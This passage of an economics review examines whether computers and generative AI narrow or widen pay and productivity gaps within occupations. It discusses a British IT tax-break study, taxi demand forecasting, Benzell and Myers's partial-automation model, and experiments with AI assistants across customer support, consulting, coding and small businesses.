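Danieli replies that neither union membership nor the minimum wage should work mainly through occupations. Union membership follows industries more closely than job titles, yet splitting skewness by industry, or by education and experience, leaves a much larger unexplained within-group part than splitting it by occupation. A higher minimum wage should compress pay in low-paid service jobs as much as in low-paid routine jobs, but the variance of pay fell considerably more in the routine jobs.

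These replies make it unlikely that institutions explain everything, but they don't show how much institutions contributed. Cashiers, who made up 1.9% of the workforce, added most to the rise in the correlation part. They are a good example of skill-replacing technology, but their average pay is very low, so they are also among the people a minimum wage is most likely to affect. Danieli's data are poorly suited to detecting such an effect because they exclude the bottom and top 5% of wages to avoid errors in reported hours.

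Minimum wages can also affect firms' choice of technology. *People versus machines in the UK* (2019) describes American evidence that firms may automate routine jobs when the minimum wage rises. Downey found the opposite effect for machines that need a low-paid operator. Because the minimum wage and technology may change at the same time, their effects on pay are hard to separate using wage data alone.

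Institutions may also have played a part. Routine employment fell in many rich countries, but only a few, including Israel, had the same fluctuations in bottom-half inequality as the United States. Danieli suggests that stronger unions and wage rules elsewhere may have reduced the effect of technology. If so, the American pattern depended on weak institutions as well as on computers.

Pay may also have narrowed because workers in these occupations became more alike in skill. Unlike the other rival explanations, this one is consistent with the model, which predicts that the most skilled people will stop taking routine jobs. It can't explain all of the narrowing, because pay also converged among people who stayed. But the skewness calculation uses the total variance of pay in each occupation, so it doesn't separate the effect of lower returns to skill from the effect of changes in who held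 the jobs.

Danieli also considers whether routine workers simply lost rents, meaning pay above what their skills would earn elsewhere. Workers who ranked high in one category of work also tended to rank high in another, which suggests that much of the high pay in routine jobs reflected skill. If that pay had consisted mostly of rents, high earners in routine jobs should have had no particular advantage after moving to other kinds of work.

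### A British tax break for computers

Danieli's evidence shows that pay gaps narrowed in the jobs where computers spread, but it does not isolate the effect of the computers. For that, Danieli points to *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do* (Gaggl and Wright, 2017), which comes closer to an experiment. It uses a British tax allowance for spending on information technology. From April 2000 to March 2004, small firms (in practice, those with no more than 50 employees) could deduct the full cost of computers, software and communications equipment from their taxable profits in the first year.

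A firm with 49 employees is much like a firm with 52, except that only the smaller one could claim the allowance. Gaggl and Wright therefore compared firms just below the limit with firms just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. The smaller firms spent about £71,000 a year more on software and £13,000 more on hardware, but not noticeably more on other equipment. There was no sign that firms had kept their staff numbers down to qualify.

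Gaggl and Wright measured pay using an official survey of 1% of British workers that records the size of each person's employer. Average weekly earnings were £23 higher in the firms that qualified. The gains went to managers, professionals and technicians, who earned about £42 more a week. Clerical and sales workers earned about £9 less a week and worked half an hour less.

Among clerical and sales workers, the 90/10 pay ratio was about 21% lower in firms that qualified (a difference of 0.24 in logs). Among managers, professionals and technicians, it was about 40% higher in those firms (0.34 in logs). There was no clear effect among production or service workers.

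The narrowing in clerical and sales jobs is what one would expect if computers replaced skill there, but the estimate is imprecise, at only 1.4 times its standard error. Gaggl and Wright call it borderline significant. It is also based on weekly earnings, so some of the narrowing could reflect changes in hours. The differences between firms faded during the policy and had disappeared by 2005, even though the firms presumably still had most of the equipment. Larger firms may have caught up, or small firms may have abandoned some of their changes, but Gaggl and Wright describe the reversal as something of a mystery.

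The study also does not show whether the same clerks' pay converged. A firm that bought computers might have promoted its best clerks to professional jobs, or hired different people. Gaggl and Wright themselves suggest that the best clerical workers may have moved into more demanding work, where they would have been among the least productive. That would narrow pay gaps among clerks and widen them among professionals without any change in the return to skill, as when Dan leaves in the earlier example. The British results therefore support Danieli's account of sorting at least as much as the claim that technology replaces skill.

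Bessen (2016), however, studied detailed American occupations since 1980 in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* and found substantially greater wage inequality within those that used computers more. Bessen argues that computers require new skills that are difficult or expensive to learn, so people who have learned them earn more than colleagues who have not. Pay gaps could still have narrowed in routine jobs if computers widened them elsewhere, as the British estimates for managers and professionals suggest, but the finding is evidence against a general rule that computers narrow pay gaps among people with the same job.

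### Taxi drivers and demand forecasts

Skill within a task can be observed more directly in taxi driving, because each driver works alone and the meter records when a passenger gets in. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied 520 drivers in Yokohama, Japan, during a free trial of AI Navi in December 2019. The program forecasts demand from past taxi trips and suggests a route on which an empty taxi is likely to find a customer. The drivers spent 58% of their working time, excluding breaks, looking for customers.

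The drivers decided when to switch the program on, and they tended to do so when business was slow. Searches therefore took longer with the program, averaging 15.6 minutes against 11.7 without it. To correct for this, Kanazawa and colleagues compared searches by the same driver, controlling for district, date and hour. They measured each driver's skill beforehand by how quickly the driver had found customers in October and November.

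The program shortened searches by about 5% on average. It cut search time by 7.4% for the least skilled third of drivers, 6.1% for the middle third and almost nothing for the most skilled third. The best drivers followed its suggestions about as often as the others did, so they probably gained little because they already knew where to find customers. By the study's measure, the gap in search time between the top and bottom thirds narrowed by 14%. The weakest third had been taking about 1.67 times as long as the strongest third to find a customer, and with the program they took about 1.55 times as long. The remaining gap may come from skills the program doesn't replace, such as positioning the taxi where people can see it.

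Kanazawa and colleagues had no data on wages, so they could not check whether drivers' earnings converged too. Earnings would probably follow output fairly closely, because drivers received a fixed share of their fares, usually between 45% and 60%, and the program had no clear effect on the average fare per ride. A driver who spends 58% of the time searching can fit in about 4.5% more rides if searches become 7.4% shorter. A weak driver who used the program all the time would earn roughly 4.5% more per hour, while a strong driver would earn about the same. Drivers whose commission fell below the guaranteed minimum wage would gain less, since some of the extra commission would only replace the employer's top-up.

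Any effect on pay during the trial must have been tiny, because drivers used the program in only 5% of searches. 61% of them never tried it, including many of the less skilled drivers who stood to gain most. Wider use might change the results. If everyone followed the forecasts and the number of passengers stayed the same, drivers would compete for the same customers. Weaker drivers could then take rides from stronger ones, which would narrow the pay ratio without raising the earnings of drivers as a group.

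## When only some of a job's tasks are automated

The program in the Yokohama taxis automated only one of the drivers' tasks, forecasting demand. In October 2025, Benzell and Myers published a model of this kind of partial automation, meant to help interpret experiments that measure how an automation tool changes workers' output. In the model, a tool that keeps improving can first narrow the gap between strong and weak workers and then widen it.

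### Handing a task to the machine

Everyone in the model does the same job, which consists of two equally important tasks. A worker with skill L₁ at the first task and L₂ at the second produces

Y = [½ · (L₁ˢ + L₂ˢ)]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks, rather than between skill and technology as in Danieli's formula. As σ approaches one, output approaches the geometric mean of the two skills, √(L₁L₂), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. If σ is 0.5, output is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/L₁ + 1/L₂), which is closer to the lower skill than the geometric mean is, so strength in one task makes up less for weakness in the other. The cashiers who add up bills and pack bags are an example of this second case, because the number of customers they serve in an hour is half the harmonic mean of their adding and packing speeds.

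Suppose a machine can now do the first task with capability A. Workers use it only if it is better at the task than they are, so the input into the task becomes max(L₁, A). A machine with a capability of 3 is no use to a worker with a skill of 4, but it triples the input into the task for a worker with a skill of 1.

### What decides whether the ratio falls

A 1 per cent improvement in the machine does nothing for a worker who doesn't use it. It raises the output of a worker who does by

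Aˢ / (Aˢ + L₂ˢ) per cent

The output ratio falls if this percentage is larger for the weaker worker. That depends on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the other, and on whether the machine is better than both workers or only one.

Suppose the stronger worker is better at both tasks. While the machine's capability at the first task lies between the two workers' skills, only the weaker worker uses it, and the wage ratio falls as the machine improves. Once the machine is better than both workers at that task, both use it, and they differ only in the second task. If σ is below one, further improvements then help the stronger worker by a larger percentage and the ratio rises, because weakness in the second task limits what the weaker worker can do with the machine's output. If σ is one, both gain by the same percentage and the ratio doesn't change. If σ is above one, the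 ratio keeps falling. The same rule applies to better equipment in Danieli's model, with general skill in place of skill in the remaining task.

Once both workers use the machine, the absolute gap between them, measured in units of output, widens as the machine's capability increases, for any finite σ. Each extra unit of capability adds ½ · (Y/A)^(1/σ) units to a worker's output, and this gain is larger for the worker who already produces more.

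### A worked reversal

Imagine two analysts whose job is to do calculations and write reports. The stronger one has a skill of 4 at calculating and 8 at writing, the weaker one a skill of 1 and 2. A machine then takes over the calculations. The table gives the ratio of their output, with the absolute gap in brackets:

| Elasticity between tasks | No machine | Capability 4 | Capability 16 | Unlimited capability |
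|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 4 (4.00) | 2 (2.67) | 3 (7.11) | 4 (12.00) |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 4 (4.24) | 2 (2.83) | 2 (5.66) | 2 (no limit) |
| 2 | 4 (4.37) | 2 (2.91) | 1.59 (4.33) | 1 (no limit) |

In the first row, the analysts start with outputs of 5.33 and 1.33. A machine with a capability of 4 is no better at calculating than the stronger analyst, whose output stays at 5.33, but it doubles the weaker analyst's output to 2.67. At a capability of 16, both analysts use the machine and produce 10.67 and 3.56. With unlimited capability, calculations no longer limit output, which then depends only on writing, and the stronger analyst is four times as good at that.

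The ratio returns to 4 in this example because the stronger analyst has the same lead in both tasks. If she were only 1.5 times as good as the other analyst at writing, the ratio would settle at 1.5, well below where it started. Similarly, when the two cashiers have a very good till, the only gap left between them is in packing.

### Absolute gaps and pay ratios

Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output. They call the difference "relative inequality" when they keep its sign and "absolute inequality" when they drop it, but neither is a ratio. They mention alternatives that scale the difference by the level of output, such as the coefficient of variation, which for two workers is

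(Y_strong − Y_weak) / (Y_strong + Y_weak)

They prefer the plain difference because they always compare workers in the same setting. But the machine changes the level of output within that setting, so the choice of measure affects the result. The coefficient of variation depends only on the ratio. In the second row of the table, it falls from 0.6 to 0.33 and stays there, while the absolute gap doubles between capabilities 4 and 16.

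Benzell and Myers conclude that inequality eventually rises if a machine for a single task keeps improving. This holds for the absolute gap at any finite elasticity (σ). Under the competitive benchmark, however, pay is proportional to output, so wage compression depends on the ratio. When the stronger worker is better at both tasks, the ratio's decline reverses only if σ is below one. With σ equal to 2, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.59 while the gap grows from 2.91 to 4.33. So if an experiment found that a better tool added the most reports per week for the strongest workers, that result alone would not show whether their relative pay should rise or fall.

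Benzell and Myers do not estimate the elasticity for any real job. It is probably low in jobs where every unit of output needs both tasks, such as checkout work, and higher in jobs where employers will accept excellent writing in place of thorough calculations.

### When different people are good at different tasks

The results change if the skills are negatively correlated, meaning that people who are better at one task tend to be worse at the other. Suppose the first analyst has a skill of 4 at calculating and 1 at writing, and the second has a skill of 1 at calculating and 2 at writing. In the Cobb-Douglas case their outputs are 2 and 1.41, so the first analyst produces 1.41 times as much as the second.

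A calculating machine helps the second analyst before it helps the first. When the machine's capability is 2, the two analysts produce the same amount. When it is 4, the second produces 2.83 and the first still produces 2, so the formerly weaker analyst is now ahead by a ratio of 1.41. Anyone who compared only the spread of output before and after would find no change and miss that the two had swapped places. Benzell and Myers therefore recommend following individual workers over time.

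The second analyst overtakes the first at a lower machine capability if the tasks are harder to substitute for each other. With the harmonic mean, the two draw level when that capability reaches 1.33.

A machine that writes has the opposite effect, because the stronger analyst writes poorly and so is the first to use it. At a capability of 2, it raises her output from 2 to 2.83 while her colleague's stays at 1.41, so the ratio rises from 1.41 to 2. The weaker analyst benefits only once the machine writes better than he does. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the ratio then stops rising but does not fall.

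The general level of skill in the workforce does not matter by itself in this model, since multiplying everybody's skills and the machine's capability by ten would leave all the ratios unchanged. Benzell and Myers object on this basis to an article in *The Economist*, which inferred from recent experiments that AI helps the best workers most when the work is complex.

### Machines for both tasks

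If machines can do both tasks, output becomes most equal when the two machines improve together. In the original example, one analyst has skills of 4 and 8, the other has skills of 1 and 2, and output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula. With a calculating machine of capability 16 and no writing machine, the ratio of their outputs is 2. With two machines of capability only 4 each, the ratio is 1.41, because the weaker analyst gets help with both tasks. Once both machines reach a capability of 8, neither analyst is better than the machines at either task, and their outputs are equal.

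When skills are negatively correlated, machines for different tasks help different people, so uneven progress is more likely to widen the gap. If one analyst has skills of 4 and 1 and the other has skills of 1 and 2, two machines with a capability of 2 leave the wage ratio at 1.41, while two with a capability of 4 reduce it to 1.

Benzell and Myers warn against taking this equality literally. Real jobs contain tasks that machines can't do, and workers would still differ in those. Equal output also can't be translated into equal pay here, because if the machines produce all of it, an employer has no reason to pay either analyst for it.

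### Are people who are good at one task good at others?

To find out how often skills are positively correlated, Benzell and Myers compared maths and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Among 1,618 employed people in a national survey, the correlation between the two scores was 0.61, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. It was close to 0.8 in some kinds of work, including food preparation and cleaning, and between about 0.3 and 0.5 in others, including legal services. It was not negative in any industry or occupation.

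Maths and verbal skills are both cognitive, however, and only people who took the test are in the sample. Correlations between broader kinds of skill are often weaker or negative:

| Pair of skills | Earlier studies reviewed by Benzell and Myers | Freund and Mann's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (analytical) and social | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Cognitive (analytical) and manual | −0.4 to 0.1 | −0.15 |
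| Social and manual | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.34 |

Freund and Mann inferred skills from the pay and job choices of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018, rather than from tests. As a simplified example, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has worked as both, Freund and Mann can infer how well they code from their engineering pay, and then how well they write from their pay as an economist. If someone has only been an economist, that choice suggests they didn't code well enough for engineering to be the better option.

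If all of a job's tasks are cognitive, a machine that takes over one of them is therefore likely to help the weaker workers first. Benzell and Myers think this explains why most AI experiments so far have found narrower gaps. The prediction is much less certain for jobs that combine different kinds of tasks, such as manual work and customer service.

### Sorting into firms

Skills may be negatively correlated among colleagues even if they are positively correlated in the population. The argument builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, in which workers' outputs multiply, so a strong worker adds most in a firm where everyone else is strong too. Workers therefore end up with colleagues of similar ability.

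Four analysts might have calculating and writing skills of 8 and 4, 4 and 8, 2 and 1, and 1 and 2. Across all four, the correlation between the two skills is about 0.4. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the first two each produce 5.66 and the last two each produce 1.41, so each pair sorts into its own firm. But within each firm, the better calculator is the worse writer. This holds for any number of workers, because if everyone in a firm has the same output, anyone who is better than a colleague at one task must be worse at the other.

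For skills that follow a log-normal distribution, Benzell and Myers derive the correlation within a firm:

r_firm = −exp[−v · (1 − r)/2]

Here r is the correlation between the logs of the two skills in the population, and v is the variance of each log skill. If r is 0.61 and v is 0.25, the correlation within the firm is about −0.95. The correlation between the log skills would be exactly −1, and this one is weaker only because the formula uses the skills themselves rather than their logs.

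In the extreme version of this argument, colleagues produce the same output, so a machine can only create a gap between them. If the firm with the two strong analysts buys a calculating machine with a capability of 8, the better writer's output rises from 5.66 to 8 and the better calculator's stays at 5.66. Real firms are unlikely to sort workers this perfectly. If they hired at random, the correlation among colleagues would be the same as in the population, and the effect is also weaker if workers can stand in for one another. But an experiment in a single selective firm could produce a different result from one that recruited people across a whole profession, even with the same tool and tasks.

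### What the model holds fixed

In the model, one tool changes while the job and the workers stay the same. Over a longer period, firms can also reorganise the work. If one analyst is better at calculating and the other at writing, an employer may assign each the task they do better instead of both. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that AI changes the boundaries between jobs because it removes skill requirements from the steps it takes over, which can also change who is able to enter a job.

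Workers in the model also spend a fixed amount of effort on each task, but in practice they can use the time they save for something else. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks and, when a machine takes one over, concentrates on the rest. Benzell and Myers expect this to change the machine capability at which the pay gap reverses direction, but not to prevent the reversal. The Cobb-Douglas example confirms this for the point at which the ratio stops falling. An analyst who hands over the calculations can spend twice as long writing, so she gains from delegating to any machine with more than half her own skill. The weaker analyst therefore starts using the machine at a capability of 0.5 instead of 1, and the stronger one at 2 instead of 4, but the ratio still falls from 4 to 2 and stays there.

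It makes a bigger difference if the firm can choose how much machinery to give each worker. In Freund and Mann's model, firms rent machines and use more of them with more productive workers. Leaving out random fluctuations, a worker's pay is

ln w = μ + Σ tⱼ · ln Lⱼ

where tⱼ is the share of working time the job requires for task j and μ is the same for everyone in the occupation. The log of the wage ratio is then the average of the stronger worker's leads in the different tasks, weighted by time. When a machine takes over calculating, writing gets all the weight. Since the stronger analyst is four times as good at both, the ratio stays at 4, however good the machine is, whereas in Benzell and Myers's Cobb-Douglas case it falls to 2. Their model fits a tool that supplies everyone with the same input, such as one forecast for each driver. Freund and Mann's fits one that a faster worker uses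 more, such as software that processes each claim as it comes in. In their model, full automation of a task narrows the wage ratio only if the stronger worker's lead in that task was above her average lead in the others, which is also Danieli's rule.

Freund and Mann give the example of a lawyer who specialises in document processing. If software takes over that task, the lawyer loses relative to a colleague who is better with clients. In their 2025 projections for language models, office staff who are good with customers or at coordinating work gain in the same way, while those who specialise in processing information lose. Whether this narrows the pay gap within an occupation depends on which group earned more to begin with.

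Benzell and Myers also assume that workers know how good the machine is. If workers misjudge it, the ratio can end up higher or lower. If the calculating machine has a capability of 2, the stronger of the original analysts should ignore it and the weaker one should use it, which gives a Cobb-Douglas ratio of 2.83. If both use it, the ratio is 2, but only because the stronger analyst's output drops from 5.66 to 4. If neither uses it, the ratio stays at 4. Workers may also differ in how well they use the machine, and Benzell and Myers note that their predictions become less clear-cut if this ability is negatively correlated with other skills.

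Finally, their model assumes that prices don't respond and nobody changes jobs, while Freund and Mann's 2026 version allows for both. In its projections, the people who gain most and the people who lose most both stay in the occupations most exposed to AI. Those who lose often have no better job to move to, because the same automation also reduces what they could earn in the jobs that would otherwise suit them best.

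## What experiments with AI found about strong and weak performers

In Benzell and Myers's model, a tool can narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak workers, depending on how their skills are correlated and how good the tool is. Experiments can show which happens with a particular tool in a particular job. They list ten such studies, of which seven found narrower gaps and three wider ones. One of the seven is the study of Yokohama taxi drivers. The others concern generative AI, which writes text or computer code on request.

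### Customer support, consulting, coding and writing

Four of the best-known studies that found a narrowing gap between strong and weak performers are *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), on customer support; *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026), on consulting; *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues), on programming; and *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), on professional writing. The figures in the table come from summaries in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) and *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (by the economist Alex Imas, 2026).

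| Study | Participants | AI tool | Average effect | Weak and strong performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | Assistant built on a GPT model | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 30% to 34% more for novices and less skilled agents, little change for the most experienced |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | 12.2% more tasks completed, 25.1% faster | Gains of about 43% for the weaker half, 17% for the stronger half |
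| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | Coding assistant | 26% more tasks completed | Larger gains for less experienced developers |
| Noy and Zhang | 444 university-educated professionals | ChatGPT | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | Larger gains for people who had performed worse beforehand |

The customer support study comes closest to ordinary work. A large American software company introduced the assistant in stages, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting for it. If an agent who resolves 2 issues an hour improves by 30% and one who resolves 3 does not improve, the ratio of their output falls from 1.5 to 1.15. In the study, the most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined a little.

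Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied how GPT-4 affected the work of consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Scores rose by 43% for weaker performers and 17% for stronger ones, gains that would reduce a ratio of 1.5 between the two groups to about 1.23. But a consulting report that graders score 43% higher is not necessarily worth 43% more to a client. The gains also came from tasks that GPT-4 could do well. On a task beyond its abilities, according to Imas, consultants with GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers.

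In the programming experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui and colleagues measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, the changes a developer submits to a shared body of code. The success rate of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 5.5 percentage points, so this count may overstate the gain.

Noy and Zhang's study is now mainly of historical interest because it used the ChatGPT of early 2023. Benzell and Myers also report that the gap between strong and weak performers narrowed in randomised trials of legal work (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) and advertising copywriting (Chen and Chan, 2024).

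### A test across levels of education

Workers at one company have usually passed the same selection process, so studying them cannot show much about people with very different schooling. Cruces and colleagues therefore ran their experiment outside firms. Between September and November 2025, they asked 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to find the cause in a short report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

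Without the assistant, people who had completed more than half of a university or other post-school course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less education. With it, the difference was 0.14. The more educated group improved by 0.83 standard deviations and the less educated group by 1.24.

Much of this improvement came from text the AI wrote. Among participants who used the assistant, 64% copied a complete AI-written text into their answer. Equal scores achieved this way do not necessarily lead to equal pay, as in the case where machines did both of the analysts' tasks.

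Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without the assistant. Less educated people who had had access to it did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, than those who had not. The education gap was 0.20 among people who had had access and 0.30 among those who had not, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The assistant had narrowed the gap in the work people handed in much more than the gap in what they could explain on their own.

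### Kenyan entrepreneurs, debaters and investors

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern among 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the others received standard business guides. The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began, and combined revenues and profits into a single measure of performance.

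On average, the assistant had no clear effect. But owners whose businesses had been above the median did about 15% better with it, while the rest did about 8% worse. If a strong performer had earned twice the profit of a weak one, changes of that size would raise the ratio from 2 to 2.5. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weak performers and makes a more cautious claim about the gain for strong ones.

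In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. They later concluded that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the result it explains, because it comes from an exploratory reading of messages and surveys.

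Two other randomised trials on Benzell and Myers's list found that AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. In Roldán-Monés's study of a university debating competition, the more able debaters gained more from AI. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that AI increased inequality in investment analysis. Debaters have to choose between arguments and investors between predictions, and, like business owners, they often can't tell at the time which choice is best.

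The evidence on programming is mixed. Imas describes a study at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, where junior employees gained more from a coding assistant and senior ones had no significant gain. In an evaluation at Google, however, more experienced developers gained more. Using data on more than 160,000 developers, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) also found gains concentrated among the experienced. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster.

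### Why the results differ

An AI assistant trained on past work can pass on the best workers' methods to others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report suggestive evidence of this in customer support in the 2023 version of their paper. If so, the best agents would gain little, because the assistant recommends what they already do. Newer agents also improved faster with the assistant, which suggests they learned some of these methods themselves.

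AI may also help only people who lack a particular skill. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of studies in several fields, gives the example of AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes. They save the most time for doctors who are slow at paperwork and very little for those who are efficient. The review also notes that support agents gained more from AI on relatively rare problems. Even good agents have had little practice with those, so the skill that matters may vary from one customer to the next. Althoff and Reichardt cite the experiments that found narrower gaps as their reason for including simplification in their model.

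Neither mechanism explains why weak performers would do worse with AI than without it. That can happen only if the user is able to act on bad output. Suppose an AI assistant gives two shopkeepers the same ten suggestions, five of which would each raise profit by 3% and five of which would each lower it by 3%. A shopkeeper who follows four good suggestions and one bad one gains about 9%, while one who follows two good suggestions and three bad ones loses about 3%.

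Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, argue that less experienced workers may need more time to find and correct a model's errors. But the ability to judge AI output is not always the same as skill at the job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked people to teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained, while university grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at this gained little or did worse. When Anand and Idan also provided maps of the main concepts, results varied less. If the same ability predicts who gains in other kinds of work, AI could change who the strong performers are without narrowing the gap between strong and weak.

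Even in the Argentine experiment, the more educated participants used the assistant somewhat better. They gave it more detailed instructions and were 10 percentage points less likely to copy its text in full. But copying did little harm in this task, because the copied answers were usually good. Weak performers should catch up in work like this and fall behind in jobs that consist mostly of choosing between suggestions. This prediction fits most of the studies, but not the conflicting results on programming.

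### Weak performers who would have improved anyway

Most of these studies sort people by their earlier performance, which is partly luck. The lowest-scoring group includes some people who had a bad month, and their scores tend to rise the next month whether or not they get a new tool. The top group's scores tend to fall for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, can look like a narrowing gap.

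*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest experiments so far. In January and February 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba randomly gave an assistant based on its Qwen models to about half of 5,940 customer service agents, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. On average, customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and chats became 1.1% shorter.

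Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their average rating in the previous four weeks. They estimate that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. If these estimates are correct, this would be the sharpest narrowing of the gap between strong and weak performers in any of these studies.

But those earlier ratings were noisy. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, leaving about 37 ratings per agent, and individual ratings vary so much that an agent's average would typically be off by about 0.3 points. Agents rated low partly by chance would tend to rebound even without the assistant. Comparing low-rated agents who got the assistant with low-rated agents who did not would account for this, since both groups would rebound equally. Ni and colleagues' regressions adjust for changes that affect all agents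 on a given day, but not separately for each fifth. The estimated gain of 0.81 in the lowest fifth is also almost the same as those agents' raw increase, from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimate therefore probably includes some of the rebound, unless low-rated agents without the assistant did not improve at all.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Agents in the bottom fifth used the assistant in only 39% of chats. Ni and colleagues' estimates imply that using it in every chat would have raised their average rating to about 4.3, above the 4.0 that the top fifth earned before the experiment.

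Ni and colleagues' results on speed are more reliable, because they sorted agents by ratings, not speed. With access to the assistant, agents in the lowest fifth finished chats 5.7% faster, while those in the highest fifth were no faster overall. The best agents' customers also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines. Agents handled several chats at once, and the best ones seem to have spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant.

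Otis and colleagues reduced the effect of regression to the mean by averaging three surveys and by comparing weak performers who had the assistant with weak performers who did not. Any remaining effect would have made the gap look narrower, so it would not explain the wider gap they found. Cruces and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping people by education, which does not change from month to month.

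### How the scale affects the gap

A grading scale with a maximum can make a gap look narrower than it is, because people at the top have no room to improve. Among participants in the Argentine experiment who had the assistant, 21% of the more educated and 13% of the less educated scored at least 9.75 out of 10. The limit may therefore hide part of the remaining gap, but most people in both groups scored below 9.75. Alibaba's ratings stop at 5, which limits how much good agents can gain but cannot explain why their ratings fell.

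The choice of what to count matters too. Cruces and colleagues recorded how many participants correctly identified the cause of the business problem. The same results give very different ratios depending on whether one counts right answers or wrong ones:

| | Less educated | More educated | Higher rate divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the cause, without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 1.31 |
| Found the cause, with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 1.05 |
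| Missed the cause, without AI | 50.5% | 35.3% | 1.43 |
| Missed the cause, with AI | 15.9% | 11.9% | 1.34 |

If a wrong answer is worth nothing to an employer, pay under the competitive benchmark should follow the share of right answers, and the two groups would earn almost the same. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the more educated group's work with AI would be worth 1.12 times the other group's.

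Cruces and colleagues and Otis and colleagues both report differences in standard deviations, which cannot be converted into wage ratios without knowing what a higher score is worth. Percentages are easier to use, but the ratio can fall while the gap in units of output widens, as it did for the two analysts.

Studies can also disagree because they measure different aspects of the same work. At Alibaba, the assistant improved average speed and customer ratings but had no clear effect on how often customers returned with the same problem.

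### Short tasks and different jobs

The Argentine experiment took participants about 21 minutes on average, which is too short to show whether people who rely on AI will become better or worse at their jobs. There is a hint in the follow-up questions, which participants answered without AI. Among people who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent little time on the task did about as well on it as those who spent longer. But on the follow-up questions, the quicker group scored 0.07 standard deviations above less educated people who had never had the assistant, while the slower group scored 0.73 above them. Participants chose how long to spend, so motivation may explain some of this difference.

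In an experiment summarised by Imas, Shen and Tamkin tested learning more directly by asking 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows how such effects could eventually split the workforce into high-skill and low-skill groups if some people respond to unreliable AI output better than others. AI could then widen the gap in workers' unaided ability even while it narrows the gap in their output.

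Experiments that give everyone the same task also leave out much of what separates junior from senior staff. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that a first-year lawyer drafts memos while a partner manages clients and plans strategy. An experiment may find that AI helps junior lawyers most with memos, but if AI writes memos well, the firm may need fewer junior lawyers.

### Whether newer models still narrow the gap

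Researchers have found that the gap between strong and weak performers narrowed with several generations of models, from the early GPT assistant in customer support, through ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, to GPT-4.1 in late 2025. Better models have not ended this narrowing, at least for short tasks that come with all the information needed. GPT-4 also widened the gap among the Kenyan entrepreneurs, one of the clearest cases of widening, only months after it narrowed the gap among consultants. The kind of work seems to have mattered more than the version of the model.

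None of these studies repeats the same task with successive AI models, so they can't show whether the gap in any one job is still shrinking. The narrowing could reverse as a tool improves, as it can in Benzell and Myers's model. Cruces and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for more capable AI models.

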